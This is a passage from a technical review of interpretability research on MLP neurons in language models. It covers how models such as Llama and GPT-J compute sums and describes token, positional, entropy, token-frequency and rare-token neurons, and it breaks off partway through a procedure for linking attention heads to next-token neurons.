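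They didn't find out how the MLP blocks combine the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. They suspect the blocks use an identity such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$, but couldn't isolate it in the model. The helix for the sum also fits Llama-3.1-8B less well than the other two models, which they tentatively attribute to Llama's gated MLPs. So the evidence for rotation is strongest in GPT-J, where Nikankin and colleagues' ablations gave a weaker result than in Llama.

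The helix mainly explains addition and subtraction. On multiplying by 1.5, it raised the correct answer's logit by 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the directions with the most variance. It also did worse than those directions on dividing by 5. For multiplication and division, no other account covered here is as detailed as the bag of heuristics.

### Separate digits, and a rough path beside an exact one

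Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, argue that separate groups of MLP neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits. To find the units group in Llama-3-8B, they sorted three-digit sums by their pair of units digits, such as 7 + 1, and looked for neurons whose activations differ a lot between pairs but little among sums with the same pair. They did the same for the tens and hundreds digits.

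The test swaps activations between two prompts. On "347 + 231 =", the model should answer 578. Replacing the activations of the units neurons with those from "261 + 512 =" (773) should change only the last digit, giving 573. Llama-3-8B switched to the intended answer on 51% of pairs for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. For Llama-3-70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. These figures are for whichever selection threshold worked best.

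The swaps are not very precise. In the units experiment on Llama-3-8B, the original answer lost 79 percentage points of probability. The intended answer gained 31, other mixtures of the two answers' digits gained 18, and numbers that aren't such mixtures gained the remaining 30. The groups are also large. On average, about 60% of a layer's MLP neurons belong to one of them, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.4% of each later layer. Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons whose activations vary with the digits, so many of them may have little effect on the answer.

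The main experiments also exclude every sum with a carry. In 347 + 231, each digit of the answer depends only on the digits in its own column, so separate groups of neurons could compute the digits independently. In 347 + 238, the tens digit also depends on the units, because 7 + 8 carries a 1. Baeumel and colleagues report from a supplementary experiment that sums with carries use the same mechanisms, but the independence of the groups is much easier to defend for sums without carries.

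Arora and colleagues also summarise work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), which describes two parallel paths for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path estimates the rough size of the answer and the other works out its last digit. If the first narrows a sum to the range 88 to 97 and the second gives a final 5, the answer must be 95. This work used learned features instead of neurons, but Arora and colleagues looked for neurons that do the same jobs in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They scored neurons by attribution on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found one for the last digit of the sum (neuron 10677 in layer 21) and one for the tens digit (neuron 9549 in layer 28).

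### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) come closest to showing how neurons compute a sum. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and ordinary sums. They found that the model adds 6 and 8 (for August) to get 14, then converts 14 into February, even though it represents months on a circle and could have rotated that circle by six steps.

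To find where this happens, they trained a small set of directions in the residual stream for each quantity. Swapping only the components along those directions between two prompts should change the answer as if only that quantity had changed. These swaps worked more than 95% of the time for both the starting month and the number of months to add when made at the last position, just before the MLP block in layer 18. Just after the block, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swaps of the answer began to work.

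They then patched between tasks. Patching from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers month questions. Patching from months into a sum gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. Even for month questions the model gets wrong, such as twenty months after October, the patch revealed the right total (here 30) 63% of the time, so the model had done the addition but failed to convert the total into a month.

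To find the neurons responsible, they measured what share of each layer-18 neuron's output vector lies within the directions for the answer to a sum. They set a threshold of 0.4 by eye, and 28 of the 14,336 neurons passed. A random vector would score about 0.06, since the directions span 16 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. Feucht and colleagues then ablated these neurons:

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept in layer 18's MLP | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed |
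|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% |
| Sums of numbers up to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% |

As a control, the table includes the effect of zeroing the other 14,308 neurons in the block. On ordinary sums, this lowers the score by 8 points, while zeroing these 28 lowers it by 70. Most of the 8-point drop comes from sums of two large numbers, so the threshold probably missed some neurons that handle larger sizes. Every other layer stayed intact, and the 28 neurons depend on earlier layers for the two numbers and on later ones to turn the total into a token.

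The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's activation repeats with its group's period as the sum increases, and its output vector points towards waves of the same period. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* uses 6 + 8 as an example. The period-2 group computes 0 + 0 = 0, the period-5 group computes 1 + 3 = 4, and the period-10 group computes 6 + 8 = 14, which is 4 modulo 10. These results give only the last digit, so the model needs the longer periods to tell 14 from 4 or 24.

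Two neurons have period 2. Neuron 10297 activates when one number is even and the other odd, and neuron 1712 when both are even. Their output vectors are almost parallel within the directions for the answer, but neuron 1712's activation is always negative, so the two neurons' outputs point in opposite directions. Someone who read only the output weights would miss this and give both the same label. When Feucht and colleagues set just this pair to zero, probability moved from the right month to neighbouring months of the wrong parity. These results give some support to all three parts of a role claim. The names "odd neuron" and "even neuron" still oversimplify, because neuron 1712 doesn't activate when both numbers are odd, although their sum is also even.

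The model may compute the sum using the multiplication inside gated neurons. In 17 of the 28 neurons on the hours task, the gate vector responds mainly to one of the two numbers and the up vector mainly to the other. In neuron 8887, for example, the gate opens when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the up vector responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5.

A simplified example shows why one such neuron isn't enough. Suppose a neuron's activation is $\cos(2\pi a/10)\cos(2\pi b/10)$. It is 1 for 5 + 5 but only about 0.10 for 3 + 7, though both sums are 10. A second neuron with activation $-\sin(2\pi a/10)\sin(2\pi b/10)$ gives 0 for the first pair and about 0.90 for the second. If both neurons write the same vector, their activations add up to 1 in each case, and this total depends only on $a + b$, by the identity that Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected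 was being used. Each neuron's activation map would show a pattern in both numbers that doesn't match any rule about their sum.

Feucht and colleagues find that neurons with the same period combine to point towards the right remainder. The clean split between the two vectors appears in the questions about hours, months and weekdays, but on ordinary sums both vectors of every neuron respond to both numbers. It is therefore less clear how the neurons compute ordinary sums, which are the focus of the other accounts.

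The steering results are also weaker evidence than the ablations. Feucht and colleagues set the waves in layer 18 to a different total and got the matching month on average, but only after making the waves ten times their natural size. Results on individual prompts were uneven, and steering "three months after January" mostly failed. Goodfire itself calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

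They found the neurons without a learned dictionary of features. This is consistent with *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), which reports that many transcoder features match single neurons.

### One neuron with two labels

Suppose a neuron is most active when a sum is 3 modulo 10, meaning that it ends in 3. Under the heuristic account it is a modulo neuron, which detects this remainder and promotes numbers that have it. Under the Fourier account it is one part of a period-10 code, and only the whole group indicates the last digit. In their ideal forms, the two kinds of neuron respond differently to the other digits:

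| Last digit of the sum | 3 | 2 or 4 | 1 or 5 | 0 or 6 | 7 or 9 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wave of period 10 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 |

The most strongly activating sums would all end in 3 for both, so a list of them would look the same. The heuristic classifier, which multiplies the activation by the output vector's score for the right answer, could even mislabel the wave. If the output scores follow the same wave, the product for a sum ending in 8 is (−1) × (−1) = 1, as high as for a sum ending in 3. Only about half of the top tenth of problems would then end in 3, which is below the threshold of 0.6, so the classifier would label the neuron "3 modulo 5" instead of "3 modulo 10".

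The two labels aren't mathematical opposites, because a perfect detector is itself a sum of waves. With $m$ as the sum minus 3,

$$\frac{1}{10}\Big[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{4}\cos\frac{2\pi k m}{10} + \cos \pi m\Big]$$

equals 1 when the sum ends in 3 and 0 otherwise. Its waves have periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, and four of these are the periods that Zhou and colleagues found. Whether a given neuron is closer to a detector or to a single wave is therefore an empirical matter, and several experiments could settle it.

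The easiest way to tell a detector from a wave neuron is to plot the neuron's average activation for all ten last digits, including negative values. Ablation gives a causal test. Removing a detector for 3 should damage only answers that end in 3. Removing a wave neuron that peaks at 3 should do about as much damage to answers that end in 8, and less to those that end in 0, 1, 5 or 6. Forcing the activation to −1 would only lower the logits of numbers ending in 3 if the neuron is a detector, but would also raise those of numbers ending in 8 if it is a wave neuron. For a whole group of period-10 neurons, rotating their combined output by 36 degrees without rescaling it should raise the last digit of every answer by one.

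The sign reversal in Feucht and colleagues' table resembles the third test. Reversing the signs of the 28 neurons' activations cut accuracy on sums to 3.0%, compared with 24.1% when they were zeroed. We would expect this if negative activations carry information. But reversing an activation changes it twice as much as zeroing it, so reversal would probably harm detectors more too.

Most of the accounts are compatible if one stage computes the sum and a later stage turns it into a token. The waves, the helix and the groups in layer 18 are versions of one representation. The long periods give the rough size and the short ones give the last digit, much like the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in the last layer of Llama-3-8B that respond to sums from 240 to 270 or to a 6 in the tens place. These neurons could be responding to a sum that earlier layers have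 already computed, which would explain how a late neuron can follow such a simple rule. This is a conjecture, because neither study traces a connection from the neurons that compute the sum to the heuristic ones, and the two studies used different versions of Llama.

Strictly separate digit groups are harder to reconcile with the other accounts, since a neuron for 240 to 270 covers more than one tens digit. The accounts also disagree about whether the model follows an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues say it doesn't, but adding the remainders for several periods in parallel is a general procedure, even if the model carries it out imprecisely. For addition in Llama, "bag of heuristics" now seems to describe the later layers better than the whole computation.

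### The same problems in words and in Python

Changing the prompt format is another way to test a label. Naganna and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the same problems as symbols, word problems and Python code. They ranked the neurons in layers 16 to 31 separately for each format, then compared the lists. The overlap (the number of neurons on all three lists divided by the number on at least one) was highest for lists of around 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell for longer lists. The set they later labelled for addition has 784 neurons, or 49 per layer. Chance can't explain the overlap, since even random lists of 500 neurons per layer would have less than one neuron per layer in common.

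They interpret the peak as a small core of shared neurons surrounded by neurons more specific to one format. Noise could also produce a peak, because neurons further down a list have smaller effects and 100 prompts may not be enough to rank them consistently. The lists would then diverge even if the model used the same neurons for every format.

Addition and subtraction came close to full performance when roughly 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer were kept and the other neurons in these layers were set to their mean values. Multiplication and division recovered more gradually as more shared neurons were kept. Removing the shared neurons made performance fall quickly.

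Both tests leave all attention heads and the first 16 layers intact, so they can show only that the formats share late MLP neurons. The numbers in a word problem are scattered through several sentences, and the model has to find them and infer the operation before those neurons can contribute. Naganna and colleagues cite a study by Mamidanna and colleagues in which a small set of attention connections brings the numbers to the last position for plain sums but fails on word problems and code. The earlier part of the computation therefore probably changes with the format.

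Naganna and colleagues' most striking result is that they could correct many of the model's mistakes by copying activations between formats. The model sometimes solves a problem in one format but not another. It gets 97% of multiplication problems right in code but only 75% in symbols. For problems that the model solved in code or words but not in symbols, they copied the shared neurons' activations at the last position from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. For division, the correction rate reached about 90% when they copied from word problems. It varied more when they copied from code, where copying more neurons lowered it. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none of the failures.

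Naganna and colleagues conclude that such failures come from the activations of a shared circuit and not from the use of a different circuit. The result tells us little about what caused the failures, because copying neurons that carry the successful run's answer would repair the failed run whatever the cause. For example, an attention head in the failed run might have brought over 67 instead of 68, and the copied activations would hide that error. The result does show that the later layers can use these activations even when they come from another format, which is good evidence for a shared code. A further check would be to copy activations from a problem with different numbers and count how often the model gives that problem's answer. Naganna and colleagues included such mismatched pairs, but their measures count only the right answer to the original problem.

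Formats can share neurons and a code even if individual neurons change roles. To test whether roles stay the same, Naganna and colleagues labelled the shared neurons separately in each format, then grouped the labels into broad families, such as remainders of the answer or ranges of one of the numbers. On average, only 30.6% of the neurons were exact matches, meaning they had the same set of families in all three formats.

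| Operator | Exact match | Expected by chance | Shared neurons with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% | 594 of 784 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% | 761 of 803 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% | 733 of 733 |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% | 424 of 768 |

The agreement is far above chance, and an exact match is a strict requirement. A neuron that has three families in symbols but only two of them in code fails it, perhaps because one score fell from 0.61 to 0.59. Naganna and colleagues emphasise the average overlap between a neuron's families in two formats, which is 0.75. This figure is high partly because some families are common. In multiplication, they report an overlap of 0.76, but shuffling the labels among the neurons still gives 0.57.

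The measure is also lenient because families leave out the details of each rule. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 3 in symbols and to multiples of 7 in code can therefore count as a perfect match. Naganna and colleagues also say that 94% to 100% of the shared neurons get a label in every format for addition, subtraction and multiplication. For addition, that can't be a share of all 784 neurons, because only 594 have a label. Agreement is lower still in the smaller models, at 6.0% for division in Llama-3.2-1B.

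Comparing whole activation maps would avoid the thresholds and families. Feucht and colleagues did this informally for their 28 neurons, and the maps look alike across sums, hours, months and weekdays. Neuron 8409, for instance, responds the same way to seven hours after 06:00 and seven months after June. A similar comparison for the 784 shared addition neurons would show how much of the disagreement between formats comes from the neurons and how much from the labelling procedure.

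## Roles that neurons play across all text

Every arithmetic label in the last two sections came from a search that began with a task. Other researchers start without one. They record activations on large samples of ordinary text, or look for unusual patterns in the weights, and see what kinds of neuron turn up. They have described several roles that aren't tied to any one subject:

| Role | What the neuron does | Strongest evidence |
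|---|---|---|
| Token detector | activates on one word or a few variants of it | activations and output weights |
| Positional neuron | activates at certain positions, whatever the text | activations |
| Prediction or suppression neuron | raises or lowers the logits of a set of related tokens | output weights and activations |
| Token-frequency neuron | shifts each token's logit according to how common the token is | ablation |
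| Entropy neuron | makes the model more or less confident | ablation |
| Rare-token neuron | has an unusually large effect on predictions of rare tokens | ablation |

### Detectors for tokens and positions

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied the OPT models, which have 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, and the researchers recorded only whether each neuron's activation was zero or positive.

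The study defines a token detector as a neuron that responds to between one and five tokens and to almost nothing else. Each of these tokens must activate the neuron at least 95% of the time, and together they must account for at least 95% of its activations. The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, which is few given that a single layer has more than 35,000 neurons. For example, neuron 34220 in layer 5 activates on "weather" and "Weather", with or without a space in front. No layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but detectors across the whole model cover over 10,000, because each layer's detectors mostly respond to tokens that earlier layers don't cover.

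The "weather" neuron's output vector promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which often come next, and suppresses "weather" itself. More than 80% of token detectors have output vectors that point away from the tokens that activate them. Voita and colleagues conclude that these neurons remove the current token from the residual stream while the model builds its prediction of the next one. The tendency to point away may not be specific to token detectors, since Oh and colleagues found it in most neurons of their plain model. Voita and colleagues didn't ablate the detectors, so it isn't clear how much more of the token's identity would survive without them.

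They found positional neurons by measuring how much a token's position reveals about whether the neuron is active. With $f_t$ as the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position $t$, $f$ as its overall share, and $T = 2048$ positions, the mutual information is

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t \log\frac{f_t}{f} + (1-f_t)\log\frac{1-f_t}{1-f}\right].$$

A neuron counts as positional if $I$ is above 0.05, which is a low threshold. A neuron that is active on 66% of tokens in the first half of a text and 34% in the second half would qualify, with $I = 0.052$, though its activation would still depend mostly on factors other than position.

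In the second layer of the smallest model Voita and colleagues studied, ten neurons each activate only within certain ranges of positions, and together they cover every position. The largest models have only cruder positional neurons, such as ones that activate only before or after some point. A small model trained without position information in its input still developed positional neurons, but none with repeating ranges. Positional neurons are an exception to Geva and colleagues' account of keys and values, because their input weights don't match any pattern in the text.

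Many neurons in the OPT models never seem to activate. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% were inactive on all of the more than 20 million tokens tested. These dead neurons are all in the first half of the model, and some may respond to patterns too rare to occur in the sample. The 350-million-parameter model has no dead neurons. Voita and colleagues link this to the model applying normalisation after each block instead of before it. Dead neurons are hard to define in gated models, because the Swish activation function almost never outputs exactly zero.

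### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

A neuron that appears in several separately trained models is more likely to have a clear role. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested this on five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random weights. They ran all five on the same 100 million tokens. For each neuron in the first model, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

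A search through 98,304 candidates will always find some correlation, so they needed a baseline. They multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which turns the neurons into arbitrary mixtures, and searched again. With $\rho_{i,j}$ as the correlation between neuron $i$ and candidate $j$, and $\bar\rho_{i,j}$ as its correlation with mixture $j$, the excess correlation is

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\Big(\max_{j}\rho_{i,j}^{(m)} - \max_{j}\bar\rho_{i,j}^{(m)}\Big).$$

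Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess, the average for its best matches in the other models minus the average for its best mixtures, is above 0.5. For example, a neuron with averages of 0.75 and 0.20 has an excess of 0.55, so it is universal. By this definition, 1,253 neurons (1.3%) were universal in GPT-2 Medium, compared with 1.3% in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 Small.

The percentage depends heavily on the threshold, which Gurnee and colleagues admit has no principled basis. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on GPT-2 Small at three training checkpoints. At the last checkpoint, 11.3% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% passed 0.5 and 2.4% passed 0.6. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

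The share can be low even when the models represent the same things. Suppose one model has a neuron for some rare pattern, while another divides the pattern's occurrences equally among three neurons. The best correlation is then only about 0.58, and subtracting a baseline of 0.1 puts the neuron below the threshold. But these models share an architecture and training data, so models that differ more would probably agree less.

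Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing all universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. This would mean that about 95% of the model's MLP neurons contribute very little to its predictions, which is surprising enough to need an independent check.

Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automated tests, based on properties of tokens, grammar and topic, to find out what the universal neurons respond to. The most common type responds to a single word or part of a word. These neurons are mostly in the first two layers and often have near duplicates. Other neurons respond to a letter of the alphabet, to the previous token being a comma, or to places in Canada. The researchers also found positional neurons much like those in OPT, although GPT-2 doesn't use ReLU. All these labels describe only what activates a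 neuron.

### Neurons that promote or suppress a set of tokens

For neurons in later layers, the output weights were more informative. Nearly all of the universal ones turned out to be prediction neurons, suppression neurons, or a third kind that Gurnee and colleagues call partition neurons. One prediction neuron raises the logits of whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, most of which will be years in ordinary text. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening bracket. A partition neuron divides the whole vocabulary in two, for instance by raising tokens that begin with a space and lowering those that don't. (They also used weights to find neurons that switch off attention heads.)

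Gurnee and colleagues then applied the statistics for these roles to every neuron. Prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the model, but suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end. The pattern is nearly the same in all five GPT-2 Medium models and in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

Oddly, suppression neurons are most often active when the next token does belong to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons activate when such a token is likely but not certain, and keep the model from being overconfident. For example, if the model gives year tokens a total probability of 0.90, lowering their logits by 1 reduces that probability to 0.77. This is plausible, but they inferred it from weights and activations and didn't ablate the neurons to test whether the model becomes overconfident. In gated models, a negative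 activation would also reverse the neuron's effect.

### Token-frequency neurons

A model that knew nothing about the context would do best to predict each token in proportion to its frequency in the training data. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that push predictions towards or away from these frequencies. They used Pythia 410M because they could count the tokens in its public training data.

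Let $v$ be the list of all tokens' log frequencies, minus their average. A token-frequency neuron adds a multiple of $v$ to the logits. Suppose one token accounts for 1 in 100 tokens of the training data and another for 1 in 100,000. Their log frequencies differ by 6.9, so adding $0.1v$ raises the common token's logit by 0.69 relative to the rare token's, which doubles the odds of the common token relative to the rare one.

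To test for this role, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each final-layer neuron's activation with its mean and measured the change in the model's loss, which is minus the log probability of the token that comes next. They then repeated the measurement with the logits' component along $v$ restored to its original value. This should remove most of the effect of a neuron that acts mainly through token frequency, and for some neurons it did remove much of the effect. They also found such neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

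Raising the activation of neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M brings the model's predictions closer to the token frequencies in the training data. Its output weights alone can mislead, because they promote rare tokens and suppress common ones, which would seem to push predictions away from those frequencies. However, the model on average predicts common tokens even more often than they occur, so suppressing them reduces the mismatch.

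### How entropy neurons change the model's confidence

The entropy of a prediction, $-\sum p \log_2 p$, is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. Gurnee and colleagues came across neurons that control it because of an apparent waste. Training penalises large weights, yet neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium had one of the largest weight norms in the model and almost no effect on the relative logits. A last-layer neuron has only the logits to act on, so they guessed that it works through the final normalisation. Stolfo and colleagues confirmed this and worked out the steps:

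1. The neuron adds a long vector to the residual stream in the last layer.
2. The vector lies in directions that the unembedding nearly ignores. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and about 12 directions in it have almost no effect on any logit.
3. The vector therefore changes no logit directly, but it increases the length of the residual stream.
4. The final normalisation divides the whole stream by its size. Everything else in the stream shrinks, and all the logits shrink with it.
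5. The gaps between logits are now smaller, so the softmax gives more even probabilities.

Suppose the residual stream has length 3 and the neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 4. By Pythagoras, the new length is 5, so the normalisation multiplies every logit by 3/5 relative to its earlier value. For a vocabulary of three tokens, the result could be:

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
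|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 91.8% | 3.0 | 78.6% |
| B | 2.5 | 7.5% | 1.5 | 17.5% |
| C | 0 | 0.6% | 0 | 3.9% |

The entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.90 bits, but the tokens keep the same ranking. The loss rises by 0.16 nats if A comes next, and falls by 0.84 nats if B does or 1.84 if C does. The neuron therefore makes the model slightly worse when its top prediction is right and much better when that prediction is wrong.

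Neuron 2882 in layer 22 of GPT-2 Medium can do the reverse. Its output vector points almost opposite to that of neuron 945, so if the stream already has a component in neuron 945's direction, neuron 2882 cancels part of it. This shortens the stream and makes the model more confident. The effect of either neuron depends on what the stream already contains, which could be why Gurnee and colleagues found that raising an entropy neuron's activation sometimes lowered the entropy.

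Stolfo and colleagues separated a neuron's effect through normalisation from its direct effect on the logits. They replaced the neuron's activation with its mean and measured the change in loss twice. They first let normalisation recompute the size of the residual stream as usual, which gives the total effect, and then held the size at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect. If the total effect is 0.05 and the direct effect is 0.01, normalisation accounts for 80% of the total.

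In GPT-2 Small, the two measurements were about the same for 100 random neurons but differed widely for the six entropy neurons. Normalisation accounted for roughly 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 has gated MLPs, so the mechanism isn't limited to ungated ones. In Pythia and Gemma 2B, the share was 30% to 40%, so most of the effect must come from something else.

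Some of the methods in earlier sections would miss these neurons. The logit lens gives them no clear label because their output vectors favour no tokens. RelP holds the size of the stream constant in its backward pass, so it would give them almost no credit. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found that estimates for attention heads in GPT-2 Small were off by about half of the average true effect when they held this size constant.

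Baroni and colleagues also tested the mechanism by fine-tuning GPT-2 models to divide by a fixed constant instead of normalising. Without normalisation, entropy neurons should have nothing to act on, and the researchers report that these neurons are indeed inactive. The change raised the loss by only 0.03 to 0.10 on their filtered test data, so GPT-2 can predict nearly as well without this way of adjusting its confidence.

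### Entropy neurons in repeated text

When part of a text repeats, the next token is often easy to predict. Attention heads called induction heads find the earlier copy and promote the token that came next there. To see what entropy neurons do in this case, Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each one twice in a row. As expected, the model's loss and entropy fell sharply in the second copy. The activations of four of the six entropy neurons also changed substantially.

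The researchers then prevented one neuron at a time from rising above its average activation in the first copy. Doing this to neuron 2378 in the last layer cut the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence even though the text was repeating. This slightly reduces accuracy on repeated text, but it limits the loss when a pattern doesn't continue. In one ordinary text, GPT-2 Small wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the same neuron activated and reduced the loss.

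The induction heads drive this neuron. When Stolfo and colleagues forced the strongest one to attend only to the first token of the text, the neuron's activation dropped considerably. When they disabled two more induction heads, the activation fell close to its level in the first copy.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, looked for a similar effect in newer models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They used prompts such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is", where the model can copy "Japanese" or give the answer it learned in training. Ablating the entropy neurons made copying slightly more common. In Phi-1.5, 0.4% of the answers learned in training changed to the copied one, compared with 0.2% when they ablated random neurons. Among answers that had matched neither source, 2.5% changed to the copied one, compared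 with 0.3% for random neurons.

These results provide little evidence about the entropy mechanism. Tighidet and colleagues always took the most probable token as the answer, and shrinking all logits by the same factor doesn't change which token that is. The changed answers probably come from the neurons' small direct effects on particular logits. Tighidet and colleagues also chose the neurons by where their output vectors point, and in Llama-3-8B these vectors are shorter than those of other neurons, so they may not add enough length to the stream to matter. The test with a fixed stream size would show whether they do.

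Entropy neurons also don't obviously explain why chat models differ in confidence from the base models they were trained from. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that the two kinds of model have largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, and concludes that these neurons can't account for the difference. But the neurons could be more active in one model than in the other, which comparing their weights wouldn't show.

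### Rare-token neurons: a module or a loose group?

Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, tested whether some neurons matter especially for rare tokens, which they defined as those below the 15th percentile of frequency. They excluded the very rarest because these gave erratic results. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, they replaced each last-layer neuron's activation with its mean and ranked the neurons by the average size of the change in loss on rare tokens. About 1% of neurons had larger effects than the smooth decline among the next-ranked neurons would predict. They found no such group for common tokens.

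The researchers asked whether these neurons form a separate module, clustered together and with their own input from attention heads, or are spread through the layer. They conclude that the neurons are spread out. The evidence on attention supports this, because removing an influential head changed the neurons' activations no more than removing a random head did.

The evidence on clustering is less clear. The rare-token neurons tend to be active together, as the same researchers had already reported in *Emergent Specialization* (2025). To look for clusters, they computed a modularity score, which is high when neurons fall into groups with closely related activations. In all five models, the score was higher for rare-token neurons (0.27 to 0.39) than for random ones (0.15 to 0.19), by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5, but the difference was statistically significant in only one model. The researchers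 therefore treat the result as negative, but it looks more like weak evidence for clusters than evidence against them.

It is also uncertain whether the neurons specialise in rare tokens. In the three-token example above, the entropy neuron changes the loss by 0.16 when the most probable token comes next and by 1.84 when the least probable one does. Models usually give rare tokens low probabilities, so an entropy neuron could rank near the top of this list just by changing the model's confidence. Repeating the ranking with the stream's size held constant, and again with the logits' component along $v$ restored, would show how many rare-token neurons remain once entropy and token-frequency neurons are excluded.

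## How attention heads and neurons act on each other

A neuron gets all its information about other token positions from attention heads, either directly or through earlier MLP blocks. For example, the induction heads in the previous section raise an entropy neuron's activation when a passage repeats. A neuron's output can also change where later heads attend.

### Splitting a neuron's input by head

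Attention heads add their outputs to the residual stream, so researchers can calculate how much each head contributes to a neuron's input. At the neuron's position, let $e$ be the embedding, $o_h$ the output of head $h$, $m_k$ the output of earlier MLP block $k$, and $s$ the size by which normalisation divides the stream. With $b_u$ as its bias, a plain neuron applies its activation function to

$$z_u = \frac{e \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u}{s} + \sum_h \frac{o_h \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u}{s} + \sum_k \frac{m_k \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u}{s} + b_u.$$

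In GPT-2 and Llama, the sum over heads includes those in the neuron's own layer, because they act before the MLP block. GPT-J and Pythia run a layer's heads and MLP block in parallel, so the sum includes only heads in earlier layers.

Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 1.8 from head A, 0.6 from head B, −0.4 from earlier MLP blocks, −1.0 from its bias and nothing from the embedding. Its activation is 1.0. Removing head B lowers the activation by 0.6, to 0.4. Removing head A makes the input −0.8, which ReLU turns into zero, so the activation falls by 1.0. Head A's term is three times as large as head B's, but removing it lowers the activation by less than twice as much. The two reductions also don't add up, because removing both heads lowers the activation by 1.0 rather than 1.6.

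Each head's term splits further by token, since a head's output is a weighted sum over positions. If head A gives "Dallas" 90% of its attention, and full attention to "Dallas" would add 1.9 to the neuron's input, then "Dallas" accounts for 1.71 of head A's 1.8.

The split treats $s$ as fixed, but removing a head also changes the length of the stream. If removing head B lowered $s$ by 10%, the remaining 1.4 from head A and the MLP blocks would grow to 1.56, and the activation would be 0.56 instead of 0.4.

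A gated neuron has two such sums, one for its gate vector and one for its up vector. The neuron from the first section had a gate dot product of 3, an up dot product of 0.7 and an activation of 2.0. Suppose head A supplies 2.5 of the gate dot product and head B supplies 0.6 of the up dot product. Removing head A lowers the activation to 0.22, and removing head B lowers it to 0.29. Each head seems responsible for nearly all of the activation because the neuron multiplies the two sums, after applying its activation function to the gate sum. A head can also reverse a gated neuron's effect. For example, a head that adds −1.4 to the up dot product changes the activation from 2.0 to −2.0.

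### Heads that activate next-token neurons

The same neuron can become active for different reasons in different texts. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, used the per-head split to find those reasons for next-token neurons, which are neurons with output weights that strongly promote one token. In GPT-2 Large, their procedure was as follows:

1. Score each neuron by the highest dot product between its output vector and any token's embedding, and keep the top 40 in each of the last five layers. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, so this is the logit lens.
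2. Run 10,000 texts through the model and keep the 20 that activate each neuron most. Cut words from the start of each text for as long as the neuron keeps 80% of its activation.
3. Compute $o_h \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u$ for every head. Call a head active on a text if its value is more than two standard deviations above the average for all heads.
4. Take the heads that are active on 25% to 75% of a neuron's texts, show GPT-4 both groups of texts, and ask what sets them apart.
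5. Give GPT-4 only its own explanation and ten new texts, and ask on which of them the head is active.

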